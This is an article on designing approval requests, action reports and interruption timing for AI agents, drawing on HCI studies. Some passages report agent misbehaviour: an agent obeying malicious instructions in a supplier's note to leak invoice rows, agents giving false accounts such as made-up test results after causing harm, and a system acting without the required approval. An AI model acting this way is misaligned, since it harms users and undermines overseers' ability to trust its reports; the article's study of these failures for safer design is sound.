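> Did Marlow Print do one job for us in September, or two?
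>
> It sent two invoices for £1,840, dated 3 and 8 September, with the same description. The bank statement shows one payment.
>
> - One job: I mark the second invoice as a duplicate.
> - Two jobs: I add £1,840 to what we owe and prepare the payment for your approval.
> - Not sure: I leave the invoice open and list it as unresolved.
>
> I think it was one job because the descriptions match word for word, though the invoice numbers differ.
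>
> Please answer by 4 p.m., when I finish the total for your board report. Otherwise I will give the total as provisional.
>
> See both invoices and the bank statement

The decision comes first because a locked phone may show only the first line. The third option matters because a manager who doesn't know the answer would otherwise have to guess or ignore the message.

This version is more than ten times as long as the original, but it is probably easier to answer. Zhang and colleagues included reading effort in their measure of demands on attention. They judged it by whether a message has a clear purpose and a single request, avoids jargon, names a concrete action, and is as short as clarity allows.

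*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that approval requests offer "Modify" as well as "Approve" and "Reject". If the agent has prepared a payment with the wrong reference, the manager can correct the reference instead of rejecting the payment and waiting for another request.

A designer can test a request by showing it, with nothing else, to a colleague who knows the company but not the task. The colleague should be able to say what the agent will do after each possible answer, and what it will do if the user doesn't answer.

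### Facts that agents leave out

An agent may know something that would change the user's answer and still not mention it. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated shop. A customer wants to cancel a garden hose from a larger order, but the shop can cancel only whole orders. One agent explained this, and the customer kept the order. Another agent, which had to write private reasoning before each step, just asked her to confirm why she was cancelling. She confirmed, not knowing that she would lose everything else in the order.

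The researchers looked for five kinds of information in the agents' messages: corrections of the user's mistaken beliefs, available options, constraints, consequences, and relevant facts the agent had looked up. In failed conversations, corrections and constraints were missing most often. The researchers then added the missing facts to the last message the agent sent before first changing the shop's records. This corrected the first change more often than lengthening the message or adding the agent's private reasoning.

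Language models played the customers, and the agents used older models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5. But the omission is easy to guard against whichever model the agent uses. The designer can give the agent a form with a field for each part of the request, and have the system refuse to send the form if any field is empty. The form can also include a field for limits the user may not know about. If the accounts program can reject only whole invoices, for example, the manager needs to know that before she rejects one disputed line.

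### Showing the effect of an action

Approval requests for coding agents often display a command without explaining what it does. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing file access, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Uninformative approval prompts were part of the problem in 31 of them.

In one example, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. Codex asked the user to approve a long line of shell code that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result, although it would only change one word. A short command such as "python3 setup.py" can be just as hard to judge, because it looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script.

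Public reports can show how such failures happen but not how often, because people rarely post about approvals that went well. The collection also includes 83 weaknesses that hadn't demonstrably harmed anyone.

An office agent can make the same mistake by asking "Run payment batch 0925?" instead of "Pay Marlow Print £1,840 today from the main account?" *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends naming the specific action and its key details rather than asking a generic "Are you sure?"

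A request for approval shouldn't rely only on the agent's description of the action, since the agent can give a calm reason for a dangerous one. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), the harness, the software that runs the model and its tools, should show its own warning above the agent's explanation. The harness should also give each request a separate identifier. Otherwise, a manager who taps "Approve" on an old notification might approve a newer request she has never seen.

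### An experiment on showing consequences

Even when a request describes the next action exactly, the user can miss the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent follows malicious instructions in a supplier's note and copies full invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

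The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four approval interfaces. Each person reviewed 12 requests, six of which violated the user's instructions.

| Interface | What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
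| Full log | The exact details, the user's original instructions and every earlier step in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence | The same facts as in the full log, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the auditor example, the consequence interface showed that the file came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. It didn't label this a violation, so people still had to check the plan against the original instructions.

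Unsafe approvals fell by 31 percentage points between the conventional and consequence interfaces. About 22 of those points came from giving people more information. The consequence statement probably helps beyond that, but this experiment can't rule out that it does nothing. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the full log and 29 of 120 with the consequence interface, but only 20 people used each, and one person's decisions tend to be similar. After adjusting for this and other factors, the researchers estimated a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. They also hadn't registered their analysis in advance. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of these two interfaces.

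The small decline in legitimate approvals would matter more in an office where few requests are harmful. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and people approve the same percentages as in the experiment. Replacing the conventional interface with the consequence interface would prevent about three unsafe approvals, but it would also cause 58 more refusals of legitimate requests and add almost five hours of reviewing. If each mistaken refusal wastes five minutes, the change is worthwhile only if an unsafe approval does more harm than losing about three hours of work. A leaked customer list or a £20,000 payment to the wrong account would easily do that much harm, but a mislabeled receipt wouldn't. The percentages might change, though, because people who rarely see a harmful request may become less careful.

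The consequence statement also has to be correct. Hossain and colleagues assumed it was in their experiment, but a real system would need a monitor to trace where each file came from. In a separate test, their monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 legitimate actions. Nobody has tested whether users of this interface would notice a wrong statement. The researchers therefore recommend linking each statement to the recorded steps behind it and showing any gaps in the record.

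### Whether the agent should recommend an answer

A recommendation can save the manager some work, because she only has to check the agent's reasoning instead of working out an answer herself. But it may also anchor her, keeping her answer too close to the agent's suggestion.

The best evidence for including a recommendation comes from medicine. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, asked 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians whether injured children in simulated emergencies needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. With an AI summary of the case and a recommendation, their odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as without AI support, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone didn't produce a clear improvement, but its results weren't statistically different from those of the summary with a recommendation.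 The recommendation may therefore not be the reason for the improvement, and it didn't save time.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. People who received a recommendation took an average of 28.9 seconds, compared with 48.5 seconds for those who explored the evidence with AI but got no recommendation. Overall accuracy was similar, but people with a recommendation needed less evidence before they said the theme was present. Knowing more about the task didn't prevent this, although none of the participants were professionals in a field the task represented. In an approval queue, the same tendency would mean more mistaken approvals and fewer mistaken refusals.

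Professionals can be anchored too. In Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues' *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The AI improved their results overall, but in about 7% of cases they gave up a correct judgment because of wrong advice. The AI's estimate influenced their final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did. Its influence grew under time pressure, which the finance manager also faces with a report due by evening.

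The timing of recommendations may explain part of the disagreement. In the emergency experiment, recommendations appeared at the end of each case, after most clinicians had chosen an answer. After seeing a wrong recommendation, they switched to a wrong answer in only 2 of 71 cases. But Mastrianni and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which delaying a recommendation made people less likely to accept it even when it was right.

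For the printer's invoices, the agent can put its recommendation after the facts and options, along with the best reason to doubt it, which is why the rewritten request mentions the different invoice numbers. For an expensive or irreversible decision, the agent can hide its recommendation until the manager has chosen, then show it if it differs from her choice. If the decision depends on her own priorities, such as which supplier to pay late, the agent can leave the recommendation out.

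### How noticeable a message should be

A well-written request can still be too loud or too quiet. The designer should choose its prominence by what it would cost if the manager saw the message later:

| Level | What the manager notices | Cost of delay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent log | Nothing until she opens it | None | The agent has matched another 50 invoices |
| Badge | A number on an icon when she next looks | Small for several hours | The question about the printer |
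| Banner | A line of text on her screen, without sound | Noticeable within the hour | The agent is about to run out of work it can do without her |
| Sound or call | An alert even if she isn't looking | Serious within minutes, or permanent | The bank is about to release a doubtful payment |

A message can be important without being urgent. A £50,000 payment due in three weeks needs careful attention, but a badge is enough for today.

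To compare two levels, the designer can estimate how much more likely the manager is to notice the louder one in time. Suppose the agent finds a doubtful payment at four o'clock, the bank will release it at five, and recovering the money afterwards would take the manager an hour. If she has a 20% chance of seeing a badge before five and a 90% chance of noticing a sound, the sound saves an average of 0.7 × 60, or 42 minutes. That is well above the high estimate of 13 minutes for an interruption. If missing the deadline would waste only two minutes, the sound would save 1.4 minutes, which doesn't justify a typical interruption of three minutes.

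In *Matching Attentional Draw with Utility in Interruption*, Gluck, Bunt and McGrenere (2007) tested using stronger visual signals for more useful messages. They measured how quickly people detected ten signals and selected three that differed clearly. People found the matched interruptions less annoying and more beneficial than interruptions that always used the same signal. Workload and performance didn't change significantly, so the benefit may be mainly in how people feel about being interrupted. That still matters, because annoyed users may turn notifications off.

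The quieter levels follow the idea of calm technology, which Weiser and Brown proposed in the 1990s. They distinguished the center of attention from its periphery, which they described as "what we are attuned to without attending to explicitly". A driver usually ignores the engine's hum but notices if it changes. Calm technology moves between the center and periphery as needed.

*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to background agents. Its desktop prototype, Orvlet, shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen, with the task's status and main control. After three seconds without activity, the label becomes partly transparent. If the agent has a question, the question appears at the edge and stays until the user reads or dismisses it. The cursor doesn't move into a reply box, so a manager who is typing won't accidentally type into the answer. When she returns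 to a task, she should be able to see its current state, what she can do and whether the agent needs anything from her, without reading the history.

*Calm Agent* includes no user study, so there is no evidence yet that people notice Orvlet's faded labels in time or recover their own work faster. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that requests from several tasks can arrive together and that highlighting one task makes the others easier to overlook.

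### Reporting what the agent has already done

If the agent proceeds without asking, its report has to let the manager find and reverse a mistake. "Reconciliation complete, one duplicate removed" doesn't do that. It presents a guess as a fact, which *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying how agents behave, calls proceeding with an unflagged assumption. A better report covers what the agent did, what it assumed, how to undo it and until when:

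> I marked a Marlow Print invoice for £1,840, dated 8 September, as a duplicate. I did not pay it or contact the printer. I assumed it was for the same job as the 3 September invoice because the descriptions match, but I found no purchase order. You can undo this by choosing "Restore invoice" by 5 p.m. on Friday, when the month's books close. After that, your accountant will have to enter a correction.

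The system should use its own log to fill in what the agent did, because the agent may not report harm accurately. Among the file-access reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the harm, the agent continued as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account, such as made-up test results, in 11%.

The report should also list actions that the system approved on the manager's behalf, because she might assume they never happened. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) set Claude's email permission to "Needs approval", but Claude still created a draft without asking or notifying them. The browser's technical log showed that the system had marked the action as not requiring approval. A draft does little harm, but a user who relies on that setting has no reason to look for one.

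An undo button is useful only if the system has kept what it needs to reverse the action. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether people had recovered from the damage, 40% involved permanent loss. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. YoloFS can't retrieve a leaked password or a sent email, but a designer can give users time to cancel an email by holding outgoing messages for an hour.

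The time left to undo an action also determines how prominent the report should be. The report about the duplicate invoice can wait in the log until the manager reads her summary that evening, because she has until Friday to restore the invoice. If the agent has scheduled an email for three o'clock and she won't look at the log before then, the report needs at least a banner. If she is unlikely to see even a banner in time to undo the action, the agent should ask before it acts.

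## Choosing the moment to deliver a request

The finance manager's agent can do almost nothing until she tells it which of two sets of account codes to use. She is in the middle of a paragraph. If the agent's question appears now, the middle estimate from earlier suggests it will take three minutes of her time, plus the minute she needs to answer. If it appears when she finishes the paragraph, the low estimate of 0.3 minutes is more realistic. Holding the question delays the agent's work, so the designer has to decide how long to hold it.

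### Why load drops at a breakpoint

While the manager writes a sentence about margins, she has to remember the figure, the comparison and the rest of the sentence. Once she has written them down, she can forget them, and her mental load falls briefly until she starts the next task. *On the need for attention-aware systems* (Bailey and Konstan, 2006) draws on Miyata and Norman's 1986 argument that finishing a task frees the mental resources a person had committed to it.

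Breakpoints range from fine, such as finishing a sentence, to coarse, such as finishing a chapter. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) showed 25 people screen recordings of computer tasks and asked them to note where one unit ended and another began. Agreement ranged from 60% to 80%, so people see roughly the same breakpoints in a task even when someone else is doing it.

### Experiments on timing

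Adamczyk and Bailey then interrupted 16 students who were correcting a document, summarizing a short video or searching the web for a publication. At each interruption, the students had to read a paragraph of news in a full-screen window and choose its title. The experimenter watched each student's screen from another computer and sent the window at a predicted good moment (such as just after a correction), a predicted bad moment (such as halfway through typing one) or a random moment.

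Annoyance was 56% higher at the bad moments than at the good ones, and frustration was 49% higher. Students also rated the program as more respectful of their work when it interrupted at good moments. Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly students resumed them after an interruption, though the software recorded times only to the second.

The comparison between good and random moments matters most to a designer, because a system that ignores timing interrupts at random moments. Annoyance was 43% higher at random moments than at good ones, but with only 16 students this difference wasn't statistically significant. Only the difference in time pressure was significant. The bad moments in the video task were also unusually bad, because the window covered the clip while it was playing.

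Bailey and Konstan ran a larger experiment with 50 people. The main tasks took about half a minute each and included adding four-digit numbers and answering questions about a passage. In the interrupting tasks, which took about 20 seconds, people chose a headline or decided whether to trade some shares. Half the participants got these interruptions midway through the main tasks, and the other half got them between main tasks.

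| | Midway through a task | Between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per ten main tasks | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Annoyance at the interruptions, from 1 to 25 | 11.4 | 7.3 |
| Rise in anxiety over the session, on a scale from 20 to 80 | 11.7 | 6.3 |

The two groups spent about the same time on the main tasks. But people in the group interrupted midway took 3% to 27% longer on tasks with an interruption than on those without, not counting the interruption itself. For example, adding four numbers took 39 seconds with an interruption and 32 without.

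People in that group made as many errors on uninterrupted tasks as on interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that the participants were reserving some attention for the next interruption. If so, an agent that might interrupt at any moment makes the manager's work worse even while it is silent, and she would benefit from knowing when it won't interrupt.

Interruptions between tasks still annoyed people, especially when the task they had just finished was difficult. One participant wanted a break before starting anything else. A designer can allow for this by waiting a few seconds after a breakpoint before showing the request.

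In both experiments, the researchers knew what the participants were doing and could use that to choose when to interrupt. Iqbal and Bailey (2007), in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, tested whether statistical models could find breakpoints in tasks the models hadn't been trained on. The models detected breakpoints reasonably well but were worse than expected at distinguishing coarse breakpoints from fine ones. Notifications delivered at breakpoints still caused less frustration than those delivered immediately, and people reacted to them faster.

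### Four ways to coordinate an interruption

A system that watches for breakpoints makes the choice for the user, but it could also let her choose. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, tested both approaches alongside two simpler ones:

| Method | In the experiment | For the manager's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The new task appeared at once | The question covers her draft as soon as the agent has it |
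| Negotiated | A brief flash announced the task, and people opened it when they liked | A badge appears, and she opens it when she likes |
| Mediated | The computer held tasks while people were busy | Software holds the question until she seems free |
| Scheduled | Tasks appeared every 25 seconds | Questions arrive at fixed times |

The 36 participants played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from a building. Each diplomat had to bounce three times to reach safety, and 59 jumped in four and a half minutes. Meanwhile, 80 small puzzles appeared in which participants had to match shapes or colors. The game kept running while a puzzle hid it.

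| Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomats saved | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Fewest switches between game and puzzles | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Puzzles answered correctly | All except immediate | Immediate |
| Puzzles completed | Immediate and mediated | Negotiated and scheduled |
| Puzzles completed promptly | Immediate | Negotiated and scheduled |
| User preference | Negotiated and mediated | Immediate and scheduled |

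McFarlane recommends immediate delivery when small delays matter and negotiation otherwise. Negotiation's weakness is that people leave things undone. Some of his participants solved puzzles one at a time during gaps in the game, but others let them pile up until the game slowed down.

Players saved about as many diplomats with the mediated method as with immediate delivery, and the difference was not significant. This should worry anyone who plans to rely on a detector. The computer judged how busy players were from the number of diplomats in the air, a crude measure, whereas the players could see exactly when they had a second to spare.

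Leaving the main task probably did more harm in the game than it would at work, because the game got worse while people were away, whereas a board report stays as the manager left it. McFarlane calls his guidelines tentative for real work. But people seem likely to put things off at work too, and putting off the account codes would cause serious problems.

People also preferred different methods. Of the 35 who gave a valid ranking, 17 put negotiation first and nine put it third or last. On several measures, people did best with the method they preferred, so the manager should be able to change the setting.

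### Bounded deferral

*Bounded deferral* keeps much of the benefit of waiting but limits the delay. The system holds a message until the user is free or a maximum time has passed, whichever comes first. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) presents it as a way for users to balance awareness of urgent information against disruption.

Suppose the limit is 10 minutes and the manager reaches a breakpoint every 6 minutes on average. If breakpoints come at random at a constant rate, the chance that she reaches none within *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/6), which is 19% for 10 minutes. The question therefore reaches her at a breakpoint 81% of the time. The average delay is 6 × 0.81, or 4.9 minutes.

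An interruption takes 3 minutes of her time in the middle of a paragraph and 0.3 at a breakpoint, so with this limit it takes an average of 0.3 + 0.19 × 2.7, or 0.8 minutes. The agent is idle while it waits, and as before, each idle minute counts as a fifth of a minute of her time. If she answers as soon as the question appears, other limits give these results:

| Limit | Chance of interrupting her mid-paragraph | Average delay | Interruption cost | Interruption and idle time together |
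|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, deliver at once | 100% | 0 min | 3.0 min | 3.0 min |
| 2 minutes | 72% | 1.7 min | 2.2 min | 2.6 min |
| 5 minutes | 43% | 3.4 min | 1.5 min | 2.2 min |
| 10 minutes | 19% | 4.9 min | 0.8 min | 1.8 min |
| 20 minutes | 4% | 5.8 min | 0.4 min | 1.6 min |
| Wait for a breakpoint, however long | 0% | 6.0 min | 0.3 min | 1.5 min |

In this example, every increase in the limit helps. Achlioptas and Horvitz (2005), in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, show why. In their model, the expected cost of a limit of *t* minutes is

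*W*(*t*) = (*c* + *f*(*t*)) × e^(−*λt*) + ∫₀ᵗ *λ*e^(−*λs*) *f*(*s*) d*s*

where

- *c* is the extra cost of interrupting the user while she is busy
- *f*(*t*) is the loss from a delay of *t* minutes
- *λ* is the rate at which she becomes free, here one-sixth per minute.

The first term covers the case where she is still busy at the limit, and the integral covers the cases where she becomes free earlier. Differentiating gives

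*W*′(*t*) = e^(−*λt*) × (*f*′(*t*) − *λc*)

so waiting another minute is worthwhile as long as that minute's delay costs less than *λc*. Here *λc* is 2.7/6, or 0.45 minutes of the manager's time. One idle agent costs 0.2 per minute, so it should wait for a breakpoint. If three agents have stopped for the same answer, they cost 0.6 per minute, and the system should interrupt her immediately.

If every minute of delay does the same harm, the best policy is either to interrupt at once or to wait indefinitely. A time limit on waiting makes sense only if delay becomes more harmful later. Suppose a supplier's discount expires in 10 minutes. If the manager is still writing just before then, interrupting her takes an extra 2.7 minutes of her time, so the system should interrupt if the discount is worth more to her than that time.

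Another reason for a limit is that the model may be wrong. Under the model, a manager who has written for 20 minutes without a pause is as likely to pause in the next minute as one who has just started. But she may be working on a difficult section and not pause for an hour. Achlioptas and Horvitz noted this problem and were working on policies that account for how long the user has already been busy.

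Their data suggest that most waits would be short. They examined 4,803 busy periods among 113 colleagues over three working days. The periods lasted 43 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 52 seconds. A message is more likely to arrive during a long busy period than a short one, so these figures imply an average wait of about 53 seconds for a message that arrives while someone is busy.

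In that study, however, each person defined "busy" narrowly, with rules based on which program was active and whether the software detected conversation in the office. Someone who switched from a spreadsheet to a browser could count as free without finishing anything, so six minutes is a more cautious figure for a board report.

### Detecting a good moment

The simplest signals are already on the manager's computer. Her calendar shows meetings, and the operating system can report whether she is typing and which window is in front. Saving a file, closing a document or switching from the report to her inbox may mark a breakpoint. None of these signals is conclusive. For example, she may switch windows to look up a number for the sentence she is writing.

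The system can combine such signals with rules that the user writes. In the busy-period study, for example, such rules let the telephone system send calls to voicemail during busy periods. The system can also learn from examples. In an earlier study that Achlioptas and Horvitz reanalyzed, researchers videotaped two people at work for five hours each. The two then watched their recordings, marked when the cost of an interruption would have been low, medium or high, and said how many dollars they would pay to avoid an interruption at each level. The researchers used these labels to train models on computer activity, calendars, and the sound and video from the office.

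One of the two people, a program manager, spent an average of 21 seconds at a time in a state where an interruption would be very disruptive. The other, a software developer, spent 202 seconds. A one-minute limit on delaying a request would suit the program manager but would often expire while the developer was still concentrating. Designers should therefore estimate the time between breakpoints separately for each user.

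In *Understanding and Developing Models for Detecting and Differentiating Breakpoints during Interactive Tasks*, Iqbal and Bailey tried to detect breakpoints without recognizing the task. That matters for an agent because its designer can't anticipate everything the user might be doing.

A single accuracy figure says little about such a detector. If the manager has a breakpoint every six minutes and it lasts ten seconds, a program that always answers "no breakpoint" is right 97% of the time and useless. The designer needs to know how many breakpoints the detector misses and how often it signals one that isn't there. With the 10-minute limit from before, these mistakes have the following effects:

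| Detector | Requests that arrive mid-paragraph | Average delay | Interruption cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 19% | 4.9 min | 0.8 min |
| Misses half the breakpoints | 43% | 6.8 min | 1.5 min |
| Misses half, and gives a false signal every 12 minutes on average | 59% | 4.9 min | 1.9 min |
| No detector, immediate delivery | 100% | 0 min | 3.0 min |

Even the third detector, which is wrong half the time it signals a breakpoint, removes more than a third of the disruption from interruptions. This assumes that she is busy when every request arrives and that a false signal is no worse than a random moment. If the detector signals a breakpoint when she has only paused to think, the request may reach her at the worst possible time.

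Better detection usually requires more observation, which can intrude on people's privacy. A microphone can tell whether the manager is talking to someone, but it also picks up colleagues who never agreed to be monitored. In the busy-period study, software kept a timed log of computer activity and uploaded it to a server. The participants had given permission, but an employer could use such a log to check how long people spend at their desks.

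The designer can weigh this drawback against the time saved. Replacing the worst detector in the table with a perfect one would save 1.1 minutes per request, or about seven minutes a day with six requests. The designer can ask the manager whether she would accept a microphone to save that time. If she wouldn't, the calendar and the keyboard are enough to start with. The software can process their data on her computer and send the agent only "deliver now" or "hold".

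### When the user is waiting for the agent

During a short wait for an agent, a user may be checking its work or doing something else, even if she seems free to be interrupted. Pu and colleagues studied these waits, first by interviewing 12 people who used agents daily at a large technology company. One said that a task might take "five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often watched the agent for mistakes, though they mostly found its working notes hard to follow, and 11 sometimes switched to other work.

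The researchers then built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent's window. It points out decisions the agent made without instructions and suggests ideas to explore. The user can discuss either without affecting the agent's work. In an experiment, 16 people made short videos or built simple web tools, once with Sidecar and once without. Their median wait was a little over a minute.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
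|---|---|---|
| Waits during which people left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Share of waiting time spent on other tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Feeling that attention was fragmented, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Feeling of making progress during the wait, from 1 to 7 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand, from 1 to 7 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The survey figures are medians. While the agent was still working, six people used Sidecar to find decisions they didn't want, and one said that such a warning could justify stopping the task early.

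But mental demand doubled, even though Sidecar never required an answer. Participants had to interpret each suggestion and relate it to what the agent was doing. One described a loop in which a new suggestion appeared while they were still following up on the last one. People who have time to spare while waiting may therefore have little attention to spare, so designers shouldn't fill every wait with questions. Sidecar holds back new suggestions while the user is typing to the agent and drops old ones that no longer apply.

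These results come from one session of about an hour, on tasks the researchers assigned, and five people said that novelty affected their interest. Participants also had only one task that mattered. For the finance manager, who has a report to finish, staying with the agent would be a failure.

The people who switched away had a different problem, which Pu and colleagues call divided monitoring. Six of the 16 described having to return to the agent in case it had stalled or needed them, and one said "your vigilance is everywhere". Waiting for a breakpoint doesn't prevent this, because the manager may check on the agent before any request arrives. The agent could help by telling her at the start that it will notify her if it needs her and that it expects no questions before 11:30. Pu and colleagues tried using a language model to predict how long a wait would last, but its predictions were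 too inaccurate and usually overestimated the wait, so the agent should give a time like 11:30 only when its plan supports it.

### Where breakpoint results may not apply

In Bailey and Konstan's experiment, the interruption took about 20 seconds and required only the information in the window. An agent's question may need more thought. To settle the printer's two invoices, the manager might have to find an old email and phone a colleague, which could take ten minutes. After that, she will have trouble finding her place in the report, even if she stopped at the end of a sentence.

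The designer can match the size of the breakpoint to the size of the question. A one-tap approval can appear after the user finishes a paragraph, while a question that requires documents should wait until she finishes a whole section or leaves for lunch. Iqbal and Bailey found that detectors are poor at distinguishing small breakpoints from large ones, so it may be more reliable to show a badge such as "about 10 minutes, needed by noon" and let her decide when to start.

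The participants also had instructions to respond immediately, and they were always at the computer, but the manager may be away from hers. If she hasn't touched the keyboard for five minutes, she may be reading printed accounts, sitting in a meeting or on her way home, and a detector that relies on typing could treat all of these as one long breakpoint. If a banner appears while she is away and disappears after ten seconds, she won't see it.

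The system should therefore treat absence as a separate state. When her screen is locked or her calendar shows a meeting, it holds the request and decides whether to contact her by phone. If she is getting coffee for ten minutes, leaving the agent idle is equivalent to losing two minutes of her time, less than she would lose to a typical interruption. If she is in an hour-long meeting, the equivalent loss is 12 minutes, close to the high estimate of 13 for an interruption, and a buzzing phone would also disturb other people. The agent should contact her during the meeting only if something else depends on her answer, such as a payment that the bank will release before the meeting ends.

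None of these experiments tested the moment when someone comes back to her desk. She may have returned with a sentence in her head that she wants to write down, so this moment may not be the natural breakpoint it looks like. Until someone tests this, a badge is safer than a banner for the first few minutes.

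## Grouping notifications into batches

Suppose the finance manager's four agents each send her one request an hour. Even if every request is well written, she has to leave her board report four times an hour and find her place again each time. If the system holds the requests and delivers them in an hourly batch, she leaves the report only once an hour. She still has to answer all four requests, so batching reduces task switching but not the time she spends answering.

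The number of switches seems to matter. Dolan reports that in the study behind the seven-second figure, how often people checked their phones and how many notifications they got predicted their distraction better than total screen time did.

Batching also has drawbacks. A request that just misses one batch has to wait for the next, and the agent that sent it may sit idle in the meantime. The manager has to make several decisions at once, about tasks she hasn't been thinking about.

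### Phone notifications delivered hourly, three times a day or never

Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, tested batching on 237 smartphone owners in India, most of them employed. After a week of normal use, an app delivered each person's notifications in one of four ways for two weeks: as usual, every hour, three times a day (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.) or never. People could still open any app to look for messages. Each evening they rated their day from 1 to 7, with these average results:

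| | As usual | Hourly | Three times a day | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt interrupted by notifications | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Found it easy to concentrate | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Felt productive | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Felt stressed | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Felt anxious | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Felt they were missing important notifications | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Phone unlocks | 57 | 50 | 37 | 46 |

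People who got three batches a day unlocked their phones 35% less than those with normal notifications. They also concentrated better, felt more productive and were less stressed, though they worried more about missing something. (The paper's abstract lists "lower productivity" among the effects, but this is a misprint. Its data show the opposite, as does the researchers' own summary, Springer Nature Research Communities' *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*.)

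Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but had no other clear effect. They may help a little in other ways, since on most measures their average fell between those for normal delivery and three batches a day. With about 60 people per group, the experiment was too small to detect such a small effect.

Getting no notifications made people more anxious and didn't significantly improve their concentration. In *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), a preregistered trial with 205 people, turning notifications off for a week also increased people's fear of missing out, and it didn't change how often they checked their phones. An agent that stays silent until evening may therefore not give the manager a calm day, because she may keep opening the app to see whether it needs her input.

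The benefits of three batches a day are less certain than the table suggests. Fitz and colleagues measured more than 20 outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons, and several effects only just reached significance. They also excluded 108 people who completed too few surveys, although people in the batched groups were no more likely to drop out than the others.

### Email

The evidence on email is weaker and more mixed. In *Checking email less frequently reduces stress* (2015), Kushlev and Dunn asked 124 adults, about two-thirds of them students, to check email three times a day with alerts off for one week and as often as they could for another. They actually checked about 5 times a day under the limit and 13 without it, and answered about the same number of messages.

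Participants' daily stress was slightly lower in the limited week (1.46 instead of 1.55 on a scale from 0 to 4). They didn't feel more productive, and when they rated the week as a whole, the difference in stress disappeared. Kushlev and Dunn warn that they tested many outcomes, so the effect on stress could be a coincidence.

In *Email Duration, Batching and Self-interruption*, Mark, Iqbal and colleagues (2016) found no link between batching email and stress. They logged the computer use of 40 employees at a large company for about 12 workdays each and used heart monitors to estimate their stress. Eleven of the 40 were "batchers", who did at least half of their email in their three busiest email hours. On days with a lot of email, batchers rated their productivity higher than people with a mixed pattern did, but only six people had a mixed pattern.

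The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Kushlev and Dunn told people when to check their email, whereas Mark and colleagues observed habits that people had chosen, perhaps to suit their jobs. A batcher in the second study could also have done half of her email in three hours and still glanced at her inbox all day. And because Mark and colleagues had only 11 batchers, they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Kushlev and Dunn found.

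A later trial at a Dutch financial services company, based on Kushlev and Dunn's experiment, helps explain when batching works. The company asked some teams to check email three times a day for a month, while others carried on as usual (Wijngaards, Pronk and Burger, 2022, *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?*). Afterwards, the batching teams were less emotionally exhausted, but the difference was only marginally significant after adjusting for earlier exhaustion, and it had faded two weeks later. Only 53 people answered the surveys both before and after the month, and the company assigned teams by location rather than at random.

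Batching helped more among people who received at least 25 emails a day, and less among those who thought their company expected quick replies. When people failed to keep to three batches, 72% blamed client matters. These findings suggest batching is worthwhile when messages are frequent and can wait.

None of these studies isolated the effect of facing a whole list at once. *Email Makes You Sweat* (Akbar, Bayraktaroglu and colleagues, 2019) came closer. Its 63 participants wrote an essay for 50 minutes while answering eight emails, which arrived either all together or about four minutes apart. Every email involved a task that needed some thought, such as finding a meeting time that suited three people. A thermal camera measured stress from perspiration around the nose.

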